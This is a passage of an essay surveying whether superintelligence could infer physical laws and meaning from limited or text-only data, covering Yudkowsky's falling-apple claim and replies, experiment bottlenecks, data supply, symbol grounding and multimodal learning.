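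Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He then claims, in a passage people still argue about, that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would be only "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps less probable than Newton's mechanics. He adds that the machine might guess the theory from the first frame if it also saw how a blade of grass bends.

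He chose three frames because two give an object's speed and three give its acceleration. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the distances fallen by each frame and $\tau$ is the time between frames, then

$$a \approx \frac{x_3 - 2x_2 + x_1}{\tau^2}$$

At 30 frames per second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen 0.545 centimetres by the second frame and 2.18 centimetres by the third, which gives a gravitational acceleration of 9.81 metres per second squared.

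Yudkowsky accepts that a finite amount of data can support only so many conclusions, but he puts the limit very high. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so $n$ bits can at best pick one hypothesis out of $2^n$ equally likely ones. A single frame from a cheap webcam, with 640 by 480 pixels of 24 bits each, contains about 7.4 million bits. He cautions that repetition adds no information and that a bit uncorrelated with some quantity carries no information about it. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to the limit.

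### What the apple leaves open

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, answered fifteen years later that the passage is wrong or at least misleading. The reply begins by granting a good deal. From a slightly rotated apple in two frames, a superintelligence could infer that objects exist in three dimensions, and a third frame would suggest acceleration. But the gains shrink quickly, because frame 2,001 of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. A camera with 400 megapixels is no better than a toy one if the lens cap is on.

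Next, titotal asks what someone could infer from two falling apples about Newton's law that all masses attract each other. The apples fall side by side without visibly approaching each other, which would look like evidence against the law to somebody who had never heard of the Earth. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ newtons, which would move each apple by about a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too low, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two balls in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

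Many other hypotheses explain why the apple falls. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. To get Newton's explanation, the machine has to suppose an object outside the picture that is some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it. Even then it has no reason to prefer a force that falls with the square of the distance to one that falls with the cube. To tell these apart, it must compare gravity at different distances, but gravity at the Earth's surface changes by only about three parts in ten million over one metre of height.

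General relativity is harder still to detect. The size of its corrections to Newton depends on the ratio

$$\frac{GM}{rc^2} = \frac{3.99 \times 10^{14}}{(6.37 \times 10^{6})(8.99 \times 10^{16})} \approx 7 \times 10^{-10}$$

where $M$ and $r$ are the mass and radius of the Earth and $c$ is the speed of light. This is about 7 parts in 10 billion. Over the 2.18 centimetres that the apple falls in three frames, a correction of this order is smaller than an atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the correction is some 65 million times smaller than a pixel. Astronomers found the evidence for general relativity elsewhere. Mercury's orbit turns by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers checked during an eclipse.

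According to titotal, the grass would not help the machine deduce a theory of gravity, because the machine would not know the grass's density or mass, or what keeps it upright. titotal then reveals that both pictures in the post, an apple and a field of grass, are computer graphics made by programs that contain no theory of gravity. A machine that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they came from.

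Part of this reply addresses a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's. titotal, a physicist, reads the passage as saying that the machine would give Newton's law a high probability after three frames, and would find general relativity fairly likely after one frame and a blade of grass. titotal is open about this reading and justifies it on the ground that merely writing down an equation isn't deducing it. Yudkowsky claimed only that the machine would consider general relativity. But if that is all he meant, the frames of the apple contribute very little. General relativity and Newton's mechanics predict the same pixels, so by Bayes' rule their relative odds are the same after three frames as before the first. An ideal learner of Solomonoff's kind gives some weight to every computable theory before it sees anything, so it would "consider" general relativity before seeing any frames.

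One of titotal's points is that a falling apple looks the same from an accelerating spaceship, and that different objects fall at the same rate. These facts are both a reason to doubt Newton and a clue to general relativity, since Einstein started from them when he developed the theory. But he also had special relativity, which grew out of a century of experiments on light and electricity whose results can't be seen in a falling apple.

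### A kilobyte of physics

Defenders of the apple passage reply that the basic laws of physics are short. They guess that general relativity would take less than a kilobyte to state, or about 8,000 bits, and a single frame has almost a thousand times as many. A machine that favoured simplicity would search through theories from shortest to longest, so it would reach the right one early.

But a webcam records coloured dots, and general relativity has no terms for dots. To predict the frames, the machine also needs rules that connect the physics to the picture: there is a camera, it responds to light in a certain way, it stands on a planet of a certain size, and the planet has apples. These rules take far more space than the laws do. A learner that looks for the shortest description minimises the total length, so it may well choose clumsy physics with simple connecting rules. For example, "things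 in this picture accelerate downward at 9.81" is much shorter than general relativity plus a planet, and predicts the frames equally well. If the relativity description is 1,000 bits longer, Solomonoff's prior gives it $2^{-1000}$ of the weight of the shorter one.

Defenders have suggested that the connecting rules might fit into a megabyte, and that a gigabyte of video showing a forest, the ground and the sky might then be enough. This could be right, though nobody has calculated it. However, such a video offers more varied evidence than three frames of an apple, because it may show the Sun moving, shadows turning and clouds forming, all of which the same laws have to explain. The defence is therefore strongest where the data are most varied, as with the thousand harbours, so it does not show that intelligence can replace variety.

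*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked at Google Brain, adds a separate limit, the number of steps that inference can require. If somebody has three siblings, the first a boy and the second a girl, no intelligence can work out the sex of the third, because the information isn't there. With a good cipher the information is there, but extracting it can take far too many steps. Intelligent systems reduce this work by reusing earlier results, as a child who knows the multiplication table no longer has to add. The essay concludes that a superintelligence with no knowledge of the world is a contradiction, since most of what makes a system intelligent is the stock of patterns it has already built up.

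People can sometimes infer a lot from a little data. *Think Twice* (2013), an essay in defence of fast-moving superintelligence, describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels. The picture contains about 168 bits, but choosing one face out of a thousand famous ones takes only ten, and the participants had seen Napoleon before. A small amount of new data can be enough for a learner that already has a short list of hypotheses that includes the right one, but that list has to come from earlier data or be built in.

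### Thinking and experimenting

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a broader objection in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. He imagines that a machine smarter than any human appears on February 12, 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says that "not much" happens the next day. He quotes a scenario in which such a machine solves protein folding within hours, orders some proteins by email and has working nanotechnology two days later. Kelly thinks this scenario confuses intelligence with work. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age by reading everything ever published about them, because the papers don't contain the answer. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Fast simulations don't remove the need for experiments, since somebody has to check them against real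 cells, which still live at their normal speed.

Research on protein folding has since provided evidence for both sides. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. It used only existing records, so those records contained much more information than biologists had extracted from them. But they included about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories around the world had spent half a century measuring.

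Published papers can contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson read some papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reporting that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go numb in the cold, tend to have viscous blood. Hardly anyone had connected the two findings. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, but it took a trial to find out which patients it would help. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that it helped those with the primary form of the condition but not those whose symptoms came from another disease.

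*Think Twice* answers Kelly. It accepts that science needs experiments but argues that a superintelligence could run them faster, waste less in each one, run many at once and choose better ones. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lower one does from a thousand.

That figure is possible in at least one simple case. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and that mixing the compounds doesn't change their effects. Testing them one at a time could take 999 tests. A researcher could instead number the compounds in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare ten mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If a mixture kills the bacterium, the matching digit of the right compound's number is 1; otherwise it is 0. All ten tests can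 run on the same day. But nine tests can't be enough, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible outcomes, fewer than the number of compounds. Yudkowsky's own limit of one bit per answer therefore sets a minimum number of tests, which counts against his argument. The researcher must also wait for the bacteria to grow.

The waiting time limits the whole project. If experiments take up a fraction $f$ of the time and thinking takes up the rest, then infinitely fast thinking speeds the project up by a factor of at most

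$$\frac{1}{f}$$

When experiments take a quarter of the time, speeding up everything else can make research at most 4 times faster. Going beyond that requires shorter experiments. Researchers can often shorten them, for example by measuring a change in the blood instead of waiting to see who dies. But they need evidence that the change predicts deaths, and they usually get it from earlier trials in which they did wait.

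Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, takes a similar view in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In an extract published in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he contrasts real learners with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and calculates the future from them. A real learner has to learn about the world one subject at a time, by proposing explanations and testing them. In his later essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he adds that this cycle runs at the pace of events in the physical world. He doubts that reading the whole internet would bring omniscience, since "Big data is still finite data, and the universe of knowledge is infinite."

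The last argument is weaker than it sounds. A finite record can be enough to find a law that covers infinitely many cases, as the record of the planets was for Newton, and the thesis is only about the important relationships. Pinker's evidence from the AI of the time is also outdated. He called the systems of 2018 idiot savants that could hardly handle problems they weren't set up to solve, which is not a fair description of the general-purpose models of 2026. His point about testing doesn't depend on that evidence.

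Dario Amodei also argues that intelligence needs data, and his optimism about AI makes the point harder to dismiss as pessimism. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expects powerful AI to compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten, but he lists the need for data and the speed of the outside world among the limits on intelligence. He gives an example close to Kelly's collider: in particle physics, clever people have produced many theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

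Amodei disagrees with Kelly about how much these limits matter in the long run. In a passage quoted by the review site Brothers Judd, he expects a "messy admixture" of two pictures he rejects, one in which a superintelligence transforms the world within days and one in which missing data leave it with little to add. He estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as genome sequencing. If he is right, intelligence speeds up science largely by finding better ways to collect data. A tenfold acceleration would then be plausible even though experiments now take far more than a tenth of the time, because the experiments would get faster too.

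### What nobody wrote down

So far the missing data have been measurements that nobody has made. People also know many things that never enter a record. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell." In an earlier book he gave the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to one side steers to that side, and for a given lean the radius of the curve that keeps her up is

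$$R = \frac{v^2}{g \tan\theta}$$

where $v$ is her speed, $\theta$ is the angle at which she leans and $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. At twice the speed she has to follow a curve four times as wide. Almost no cyclist knows this rule, and learning it doesn't help anyone to ride.

Science depends on such skills too. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. Published descriptions existed, but he found no team that had got a laser working from written sources alone. Every successful team had been in contact with people who had already built one. Those people passed on details they hadn't thought worth writing down, and some things they may not have known they knew.

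This gap is serious for a model trained only on text, but much smaller for machine learning in general. Polanyi's other favourite example was recognising a face, which people do without being able to say how. Neural networks learned to do it from photographs labelled with names, which provided enough examples that nobody had to put the skill into words. Tacit knowledge is therefore out of reach only as long as nobody records people using it. Cameras and sensors could have recorded the laser builders at work, though perhaps not how a joint felt when it was tight enough.

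Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central economic planning, describes a different kind of unrecorded knowledge. It argues that nobody has all the facts needed to work out the best use of resources, although economists tended to assume that a planner did. These facts consist largely of what individuals know about their own time and place. For example, a harbour pilot knows which sandbank moved in last week's storm, and a skipper knows how much he would pay to unload a day early. Much of this knowledge would be out of date before anyone could collect it.

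In Hayek's account, prices let people use such knowledge without sharing it. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and tin users worldwide economise, although most never learn why. The economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1960s that a computer could now solve the planner's equations in less than a second. That answers the objection about calculation, but Hayek's main objection was that nobody could supply the numbers in the equations.

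Phones, payment systems and satellites have changed this more than Hayek could have foreseen. They record where ships are, what people buy and how much they pay, often within seconds. A defender of the thesis can fairly say that Hayek was describing record-keeping in 1945. But no record shows what the skipper would pay for an early berth until somebody offers him one at a price, and he may not know it himself before then. Records of his purchases show what he chose at the prices he met, but not what he would have chosen at others. To find that out, a planner would have to intervene by changing the price and observing what he does.

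### How much text is left

The supply of human-written text is also limited. In the 2024 revision of *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the AI research group Epoch AI estimated that the stock of publicly available text was about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing at the same pace, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The first version, from 2022, had predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The date changed partly because it turned out that developers could use filtered web pages, and train on the same text several times, with little loss in performance.

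By 2025 the largest disclosed training sets were within a factor of ten of that estimate. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, and 300 trillion is about eight times as much. In the invented example of the scaling formula, eight times as much text lowered the total error by only 5 percent. If developers obtained all the remaining public text, they would therefore gain one more improvement of that size, plus whatever rare facts the text contains.

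The estimate leaves out private messages, company files, and most of the information in video and scientific instruments, so the total supply of data is much larger. It also leaves out text that models write. Such text can help where a program can check it, as with mathematical proofs, but text a model writes about cells adds no new observations of them. The thesis depends less on the amount of data than on what the data contain. Even with a thousand trillion tokens about the harbour, nobody could predict what a wall would do there if no one had built one or had a theory of how it changes the flow.

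### Data from the system's own actions

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from the results of their own actions. Their reason is that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge available from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). They also doubt that a machine that only imitates human reasoning would overcome the errors of the people it learned from.

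Their agents would differ from a chat assistant in four ways. An agent would have one long stream of experience, perhaps lasting years, while an assistant usually handles short, separate conversations. It would act on the world directly as well as through dialogue. Its reward would come from measured results, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam marks, rather than a person's opinion of whether its answer looks good. It would plan around the effects of its actions on the world, so its reasoning need not follow human patterns.

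Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language. It started from about 100,000 proofs that people had written over many years. It then generated about 100 million more by trying out proofs and keeping those that a program verified as correct.

Data that a learner produces by acting can also be far more informative, piece for piece, than records. The harbour master's table of busy quays and high water could not show whether ships raise the water. Now suppose that she tows ships in at randomly chosen times and notes the water level. If ships raise the water, it will be high 80 percent of the time, and otherwise 50 percent. If ships do raise it, each tow contributes on average

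$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

of evidence for that. After 36 tows this adds up to about 10 bits, or odds of roughly a thousand to one.

So experience can supply what passive data lack, which makes the middle version of the thesis much more credible. But relying on experience means giving up the claim that existing records are enough. Silver and Sutton start from the premise that models will run out of new things to learn from human data, as the critics had argued. Domingos can easily accept the remedy, since the data he asked for can include the results of experiments, but anyone who expected a larger model trained on the existing internet to work out the rest of science has to abandon that expectation to accept it.

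The remedy also brings back Kelly's problem. AlphaProof could make 100 million attempts because each one ran on a computer. If a cell culture takes a week and a laboratory can run 10,000 at a time, the same number of attempts would take 10,000 weeks, or about 190 years. More laboratories would shorten this, and choosing experiments well would shorten it much more, as with the ten mixtures. Other questions allow almost no choice of experiments. A town can build its harbour wall only once, and if the wall silts up the channel, the agent learns this too late to prevent it.

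An agent could practise on a simulated harbour first, but as Kurzweil warned, what it learns will be only as good as the simulator.

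## Whether text can convey meaning without perception or action

Some critics argue that a model trained on text could learn every pattern in everything written about harbours and still understand nothing about them, because it has never seen water or tied up a boat. They think this is a worse problem than missing measurements.

Whether the critics' objection matters to the thesis depends on what "understand" means. A harbour pilot understands the sentence "the tide is turning" in at least three senses. She uses it correctly, which includes drawing the right conclusions from it and acting on them. She can explain why the tide turns and what would change if the town built a wall. She also knows what it is like to feel the current slacken under a hull. The weak and middle versions of the thesis require only correct use, provided that it extends to new conditions and the effects of actions.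 The strong version also requires explanation. No version requires experience, because a model that found the theory of gravity in tide records would have learned the relationship whether or not it felt anything. The objection therefore matters to the thesis only if a lack of perception would make a model's predictions or explanations worse.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, but someone with no first language would only move endlessly from one meaningless string to another. Harnad thought the AI programs of the time were like the person with no first language, because they rearranged symbols by rules that referred only to the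 symbols' shapes, and any meaning came from the people who read the output. Researchers call the missing connection between symbols and things "grounding".

Harnad proposed connecting words to the world through the senses. A system would learn to recognize horses and stripes from its sensor input and attach names to these categories. It could then learn the word "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", without encountering one. So in his own solution, text can convey much of the meaning of other words once a basic stock of words is connected to the world.

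The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), applied the problem to language models. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict the replies very well, then cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation. It handles small talk well, but when the woman at the other end describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, it can only answer with something like "Cool idea, great job!" because it has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it cannot help.

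The argument behind the story has three premises. The first is that understanding an expression means working out what somebody intended to communicate by it, and that such intentions concern things outside language. The second is that text contains the expressions but not the intentions. The third is that nobody can learn a relation from only one of the two things it relates. If all three are true, nobody can learn what expressions mean from text alone, however much of it there is.

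The second premise is the weakest. Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub, but never given any record of what a program does when it runs. They say it could not work out a program's output. Colleagues pointed out that published code includes tests, which state the result a piece of code should give. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could get some of the meaning from these tests if its developer had equipped it to recognise them, but they count this as partial grounding. Ordinary text contains much similar evidence, since novels and court records report what people said along with what they wanted and what happened next.

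The story also implies that a system trained only on text would fail to answer such questions, a prediction that has held up poorly. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 about the bear, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) pointed out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models by then often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Today's successes are harder to count against the argument, because Bender and Koller limited it to systems trained only to predict text. A coding model rewarded for writing programs that pass their tests has learned from the results of running code, which the imagined Java model could not do.

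Bender (2026) keeps to her position in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*. She compares chatbots to ELIZA, a 1966 program that used simple rules to turn its users' statements into questions, and holds that both only manipulate linguistic form. She argues that to make sense of a sentence, readers have to imagine a mind that chose the words, and that they do this by reflex even when there was no such mind. This explains well why fluent nonsense can impress people. It does not explain how chatbots can write programs that pass their tests or proofs that a computer has verified, because compilers and proof checkers don't interpret text by imagining a mind behind it.

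Bender also attacks an assumption behind the thesis. She writes that if machines are to learn from data as generally as people do, then "everything about human experience must be representable by data". She mentions a tool for screening families in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that relies on records of publicly provided mental health care but not of private care. A model trained on such records will have more information about the troubles of poor families than about those of rich ones, and adding visual perception would not correct the imbalance.

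Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, written as a conversation with GPT-4, also denies that the program understands. But he distinguishes a "doing" side of understanding, which he grants that GPT-4 has to an astounding extent, from a "felt" side, which he says it lacks. He admits that its abilities surprised him, and suggests that regularities in very large amounts of language may make up for some of the missing grounding. He therefore largely accepts that GPT-4 can use language correctly, and most of the disagreement is about felt understanding, which the thesis does not require.

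### What can be proved about text alone

The dispute over tests in code led to a mathematical result. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) considers a learner that can look up, without error, whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. No real collection of text would give this much help. The learner must find a representation for each expression using finitely many lookups. It succeeds if the representations of any two expressions, together with a context, are always enough to determine whether the expressions have the same value in that context.

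The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in plain arithmetic. Given 2+2, it checks all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one that equals 2+2. That string is 4, and the learner uses its position in the list as the representation of 2+2. It reaches the same position for 1+3. The learner can therefore get every equality right without ever being shown four of anything.

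The learner can fail on variable names and pronouns because their value changes with the context. Suppose a harbour gate admits either every ship or only ships shorter than some secret length. The learner can ask whether "this ship may enter" is true of ships of various lengths. If the longest ship it asks about is 400 metres and the answer is always yes, there may be no limit, or only ships shorter than 401 metres may enter. The learner's representation will be the same in both cases, so in one of them it will lead to a wrong answer about longer ships.

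Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold there. Their definition also allows no errors in any context, however large the numbers. If the numbers have an upper limit, the learner can halve the remaining range with each question. For example, if no ship is longer than 400 metres, nine questions are enough.

The failure also probably has little to do with text. A person who stood at the gate and watched a finite number of ships go in could not rule out a limit above the longest one either. The theorem describes underdetermination, which also affects learners who can see. The result about arithmetic is more specific to the dispute, and it supports the other side, because it shows that statements about what equals what can sometimes replace access to the values themselves.

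### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus argument assumes, rather than proves, that words get their meaning from things outside language. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although there could never be one. They also understand "postage stamp", but not because they have seen stamps. Stamps could be made of clear glass or be bigger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a scent. All of these would be stamps because somebody pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered.

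On this view, a concept's meaning lies mostly in its role among other concepts. In $F = ma$, force, mass and acceleration each get part of their meaning from the relation between them, and most people who use the formula could say little about what mass ultimately is. A model that correctly relates "stamp" to "pay", "letter" and "deliver" therefore has some of the word's meaning, though Piantadosi and Hill do not say it has all of it. They treat reference to things in the world as one part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and missing from others, and agree that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like.

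Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a difficulty with this. Many networks of concepts could be consistent, so something has to determine which of them fits the actual world. Someone who knows the distance between every pair of towns in a country, but has never been there, can draw an accurate map. But she cannot tell which way to turn it, or whether she has drawn its mirror image. Once she learns where three of the towns are (not all on one line), she can find all the others. In a space of $d$ dimensions this takes $d + 1$ points. Human colour vision has three dimensions, so four colours could anchor every colour word, if text gave the relations between colours exactly.

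Text alone conveys only roughly how words relate to directions and colours, but Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick found that a few examples can supply much of what is missing. In an experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, they showed GPT-3 small grids made of text characters, where the position of one special character illustrated words such as "left" or "north". After seeing examples of only some of the words, GPT-3 could apply others correctly, even when the researchers had rotated the grids. It did the same with colour words and the numerical codes that computers use for colours. Smaller models failed at the grids. The rotated grids are the better evidence, because lists of colour codes are common on the web and GPT-3 may have seen them in training. If this result holds more widely, a text-trained model might need only a modest number of examples, rather than a lifetime of seeing,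 to use such words correctly.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model may need neither perception nor action for its words to have meaning. Researchers use "grounding" for five different things, and the two hold that only one of them, reference, solves the problem of how words come to be about things in the world. Linking a word to a stored picture is not enough, because the picture also has to be about something. Drawing on philosophical theories of how brain states represent things, they set two conditions for reference. A state must carry information about a thing through some chain of causes, and evolution or learning must have kept the state because it carries that information. Certain cells in the visual cortex meet both conditions for edges, so when one of them fires without an edge, it misrepresents the scene. Smoke carries information about fire but was not selected for doing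 so, so smoke without fire does not misrepresent anything.

A language model's states are connected to harbours through people who saw harbours and wrote about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that further training on human ratings can also give those states the history they need to have meaning. The argument is most convincing where raters reward true answers, since training then keeps whatever helps the model match the facts. But raters reward what they believe, so if they all wrongly believe that the tide is late on Sundays, their ratings will preserve the mistake.

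A simpler account of how words refer to things relies on other speakers. People can talk about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that has long used his name. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that language models may inherit reference in much the same way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises this debate, also reports a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

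### How much of perception is in text

Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested this in 2021 with colour, which seems especially visual. They took 330 coloured chips that English speakers had named and measured the distances between the colours in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances match how different two colours look. They then compared these with the distances between the colour words inside several language models. The two sets of distances corresponded significantly, although the models had read only text. Warm colours matched better than cool ones. This means that people talk about red and orange things in similar ways, and that a learner can recover part of how colours relate to each other from text.

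Raja Marjieh and colleagues extended this in 2023 to six kinds of sensory judgement: pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and timbre. They asked GPT models how similar two stimuli were, for instance two tones given as frequencies, and compared the answers with people's ratings. The two correlated significantly in all six. The researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel from the answers about colour. The answers about pitch produced a spiral, because people hear tones an octave apart as alike (an octave doubles the frequency, so 440 and 880 hertz are both the note A). GPT-4, which had also trained on images, was not consistently better at the visual judgements. Marjieh and colleagues treat their results as a lower limit on how much perceptual information language contains. But musicians have written a lot about octaves, so a model could have got the spiral from a textbook description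 of what people had already discovered by listening.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models trained on text and models trained on images are converging on the same representation, because the same world produced both kinds of data. Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model placed nearest to it, and the ten other captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. Then they counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. The overlap was greater for better language models. At its highest, it averaged about 1.6 out of ten, compared with 0.1 by chance.

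Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is a lot. A simple calculation suggests caution. Imagine that two models agree only on sorting the 1,024 items into 16 equal topics, such as churches or footballers, and that each picks its ten neighbours at random within the topic. Every item then has 63 others to choose from, and the expected score is

$$\frac{10}{63} \approx 0.16$$

So agreement about broad topics alone could produce the best score they found. It is still interesting that two kinds of model agree on topics without having shared any data, but this is much less than a common representation of reality.

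Their theoretical argument is about an idealised learner that places two things close together if they occur together more often than chance would suggest. For events $a$ and $b$ the measure is

$$\log_2 \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

In the harbour master's table, a busy quay and high water occur together with probability 0.4. If they were independent, the probability would be $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so the measure is 0.68 bits. A camera and a logbook would both yield this figure if every event left exactly one trace in each. Huh and colleagues admit that real data do not meet this condition, since a belief in free speech cannot be conveyed in a picture and a description cannot replace the sight of a total eclipse. The measure is also symmetric, so it is 0.68 bits whether ships raise the water, high water brings ships, or the lock-keeper moves both. Even perfect convergence on this measure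 would therefore neither support nor weaken the middle version of the thesis.

Later evidence is mixed. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the internal representations of different text models without matched examples, which they took as support for a strong form of the hypothesis. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that common similarity measures rise with network size even where there is no real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall layout disappeared, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained.

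### What a child has that a text lacks

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argued in 2026 that words matter to people because people have bodies and needs, which models lack. "Shallow" matters to a skipper because she could run aground and drown, while a program faces no such danger. This seems right about experience but is less convincing about prediction and explanation, because people often understand needs they cannot have. For example, a vet can predict how pain will make a horse behave, and a man can be a good obstetrician.

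The argument does affect the word "important" in the thesis, though. A living creature's needs determine which relationships are important to it. A model in training has only its error measure, so somebody else, such as its developers, has to decide that a great storm surge matters more than a thousand ordinary tides, and choose the data and rewards accordingly.

Yann LeCun's objection is about quantity. He argued in early 2024 that text is too poor a source, and compared it with what a child sees. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres, and he assumed that each carries ten bytes per second:

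$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

The largest language models had trained on about $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes of text, so the child had received about fifty times as much data. In later lectures LeCun reduced his estimate to one byte per fibre per second, and the training sets grew, so the two totals are now about equal. He stresses that a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read the text.

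Byte counts are weak evidence for either side. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment before. LeCun replies that a learner needs this redundancy, because nobody could learn to predict data that had none. But children who are blind from birth receive no data through the optic nerve, and they still learn to speak, reason and find their way around. This makes it doubtful that the volume of visual data is decisive, although these children differ from a text-only learner because they have touch, hearing and a body that moves.

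Other evidence suggests that action and contact with other people matter more. Bender and Koller cite research by Patricia Kuhl in which babies from English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds after short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio. In the early 1960s, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for daily sessions in a round enclosure, where one kitten walked and pulled the other along in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kittens learned to guide their movements by sight, for example by avoiding a steep drop. The carried kittens caught up after a couple of days of moving freely, so watching may have taught them more than the first test could show. Both experiments are about how young animals learn, which may not apply to machines.

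### Images, video and robots

Most leading models now train on images as well as text, so the octopus argument, as Bender and Koller stated it, does not apply to them. Pictures also record some of the tacit knowledge that text leaves out. Video adds the order of events and shows how things move, but whether a model learns physical laws from it must be tested separately.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "sensorigraph", a brain implant that records everything its wearer perceives and every movement the wearer makes, from birth. A model trained to predict millions of these recordings would have as rich a connection between words, sights and movements as anyone could want. But it would still be predicting the next piece of a record that other beings produced. They conclude that the difference between this model and a language model is one of degree, in how much information about the world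 each gets.

The recorded movements would be the most valuable part for the middle version of the thesis, because they show what happened after someone acted. But people act for reasons, and the recordings would capture the wearer's thoughts only where they showed in speech or behaviour, so some causes would remain hidden.

LeCun wants machines to learn mostly by watching and then to learn the effects of their own actions. His design, called JEPA, predicts a compressed summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. A model of a harbour could then ignore the individual ripples, which nobody can predict, and predict where the boats are going. In 2025 Meta's researchers trained a version called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on fewer than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm and its movements. To carry out a task, the system predicts the results of several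 possible movements and chooses the one that should bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. Transformer reports that a robot controlled this way moved objects it had not seen before on command.

That is encouraging for anyone who hopes that a learner who watches a lot will need to act less. But sensors alone do not make a machine learn as fast as a person. The Transformer article's writer qualified for a driving test after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's software has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and still makes odd mistakes. Planning with models like V-JEPA 2 also works so far only for fairly short, specific tasks.

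## Tests of whether models learn physical laws

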